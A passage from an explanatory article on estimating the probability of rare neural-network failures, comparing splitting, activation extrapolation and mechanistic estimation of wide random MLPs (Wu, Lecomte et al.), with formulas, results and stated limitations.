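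Which method won depended on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer networks and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer one. With $\alpha = 2$, activation extrapolation won because its errors were mostly overestimates. A tester worried about catastrophic failures could reasonably prefer it for that reason, but it does not guarantee an upper bound on the failure probability.

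This form of splitting depends on how well a simple formula describes the activations. The study removes the correlations between the activations' coordinates, then fits a heavy-tailed bell-like curve to each coordinate. On one input distribution, some estimates were far too low because the formula did not match the real tails. The method may also reach some activations that no text can produce. The study describes its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certificates.

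### Mechanistic estimation

Activation extrapolation still requires running the network on samples to collect activations. The Alignment Research Center is working on methods that run no samples through the network. It is mainly concerned about failures that are too rare to show up in training or testing but become common when conditions change.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) presents a way to estimate the average output of fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method passes a description of the whole input distribution through the network instead of running individual inputs.

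The description begins with the mean and covariance of the values in a layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ turns a mean $\mu$ into $W\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$. Next comes the activation function. If the input $Z$ to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, Z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

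where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point.

This formula can detect a neuron that almost never fires. A neuron with $\mu = -4.75$ and $\sigma = 1$ fires on one input in a million, and the formula gives its average output as $2 \times 10^{-7}$. If its output weight is a million, the neuron raises the network's average output by 0.2. A training set of 100,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none that make the neuron fire, in which case the neuron has no effect on the sharpness.

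After a ReLU layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve, so Wu and colleagues also track higher cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from one. The third cumulants, for example, describe its skewness. To update the cumulants at each activation function, the method expands the function in a series of polynomials and keeps the leading terms. Different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, so the terms that link them shrink quickly. The terms that link a neuron to itself do not, so the method has to treat them separately. In an experiment without this adjustment, the error did not shrink as the network became wider.

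Computing higher cumulants takes a lot of work. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 covariances, 17 million third cumulants and 4 billion fourth cumulants, counting repeats. A compressed representation reduces the work by a factor of about the network's width $n$.

The main theorem applies to networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers. To reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ on a network of width $n$, sampling takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations, because it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of $n^2$ operations each. When $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, the new method takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations, so its advantage over sampling grows with the width.

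Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of width 256 against reference values from $2^{34}$ samples, about 17 billion. With equal computation, the compressed versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth cumulants. (These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code also spends much of its running time on other work.)

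For rare events, the last activation function was changed to return 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. At probabilities around $2 \times 10^{-6}$, its typical error was less than 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples would have had about a 1% chance of producing the event even once, and sampling would need more than 6 million to reach the same accuracy. Down to probabilities of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, the method was better than all the alternatives tested.

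All these results are for untrained networks, and the theorem limits the average error over random networks, not the error for a particular one. Training makes the weights depend on one another, which undermines the approximations. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less accurate as the network learns. Earlier, Fischer and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits by passing only means and covariances from layer to layer. Treating every layer as a bell curve may be good enough for estimating average performance, but the error is likely to be greatest in the tails, where rare failures are.

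For trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part that training has selected and a random remainder, which they expect to require information about how training proceeded. They conjecture that, given this information, a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating a network's average behaviour. For example, it would be able to predict how often one chess network beats another without having them play. The results on random networks are encouraging but provide little evidence about whether such a broad conjecture is true. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for photographs or for the messages that people send to a chatbot.

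### The role of the failure event

Importance sampling, splitting and mechanistic estimation all depend on the definition of failure. If a developer switches from counting gibberish to counting harmful answers, the proposal in importance sampling has to favour different outputs, the score in splitting has to measure closeness to a harmful answer, and the final function in the mechanistic calculation changes. The estimate changes too, but the network's sharpness stays the same because it depends only on the weights, the training data and the training loss.
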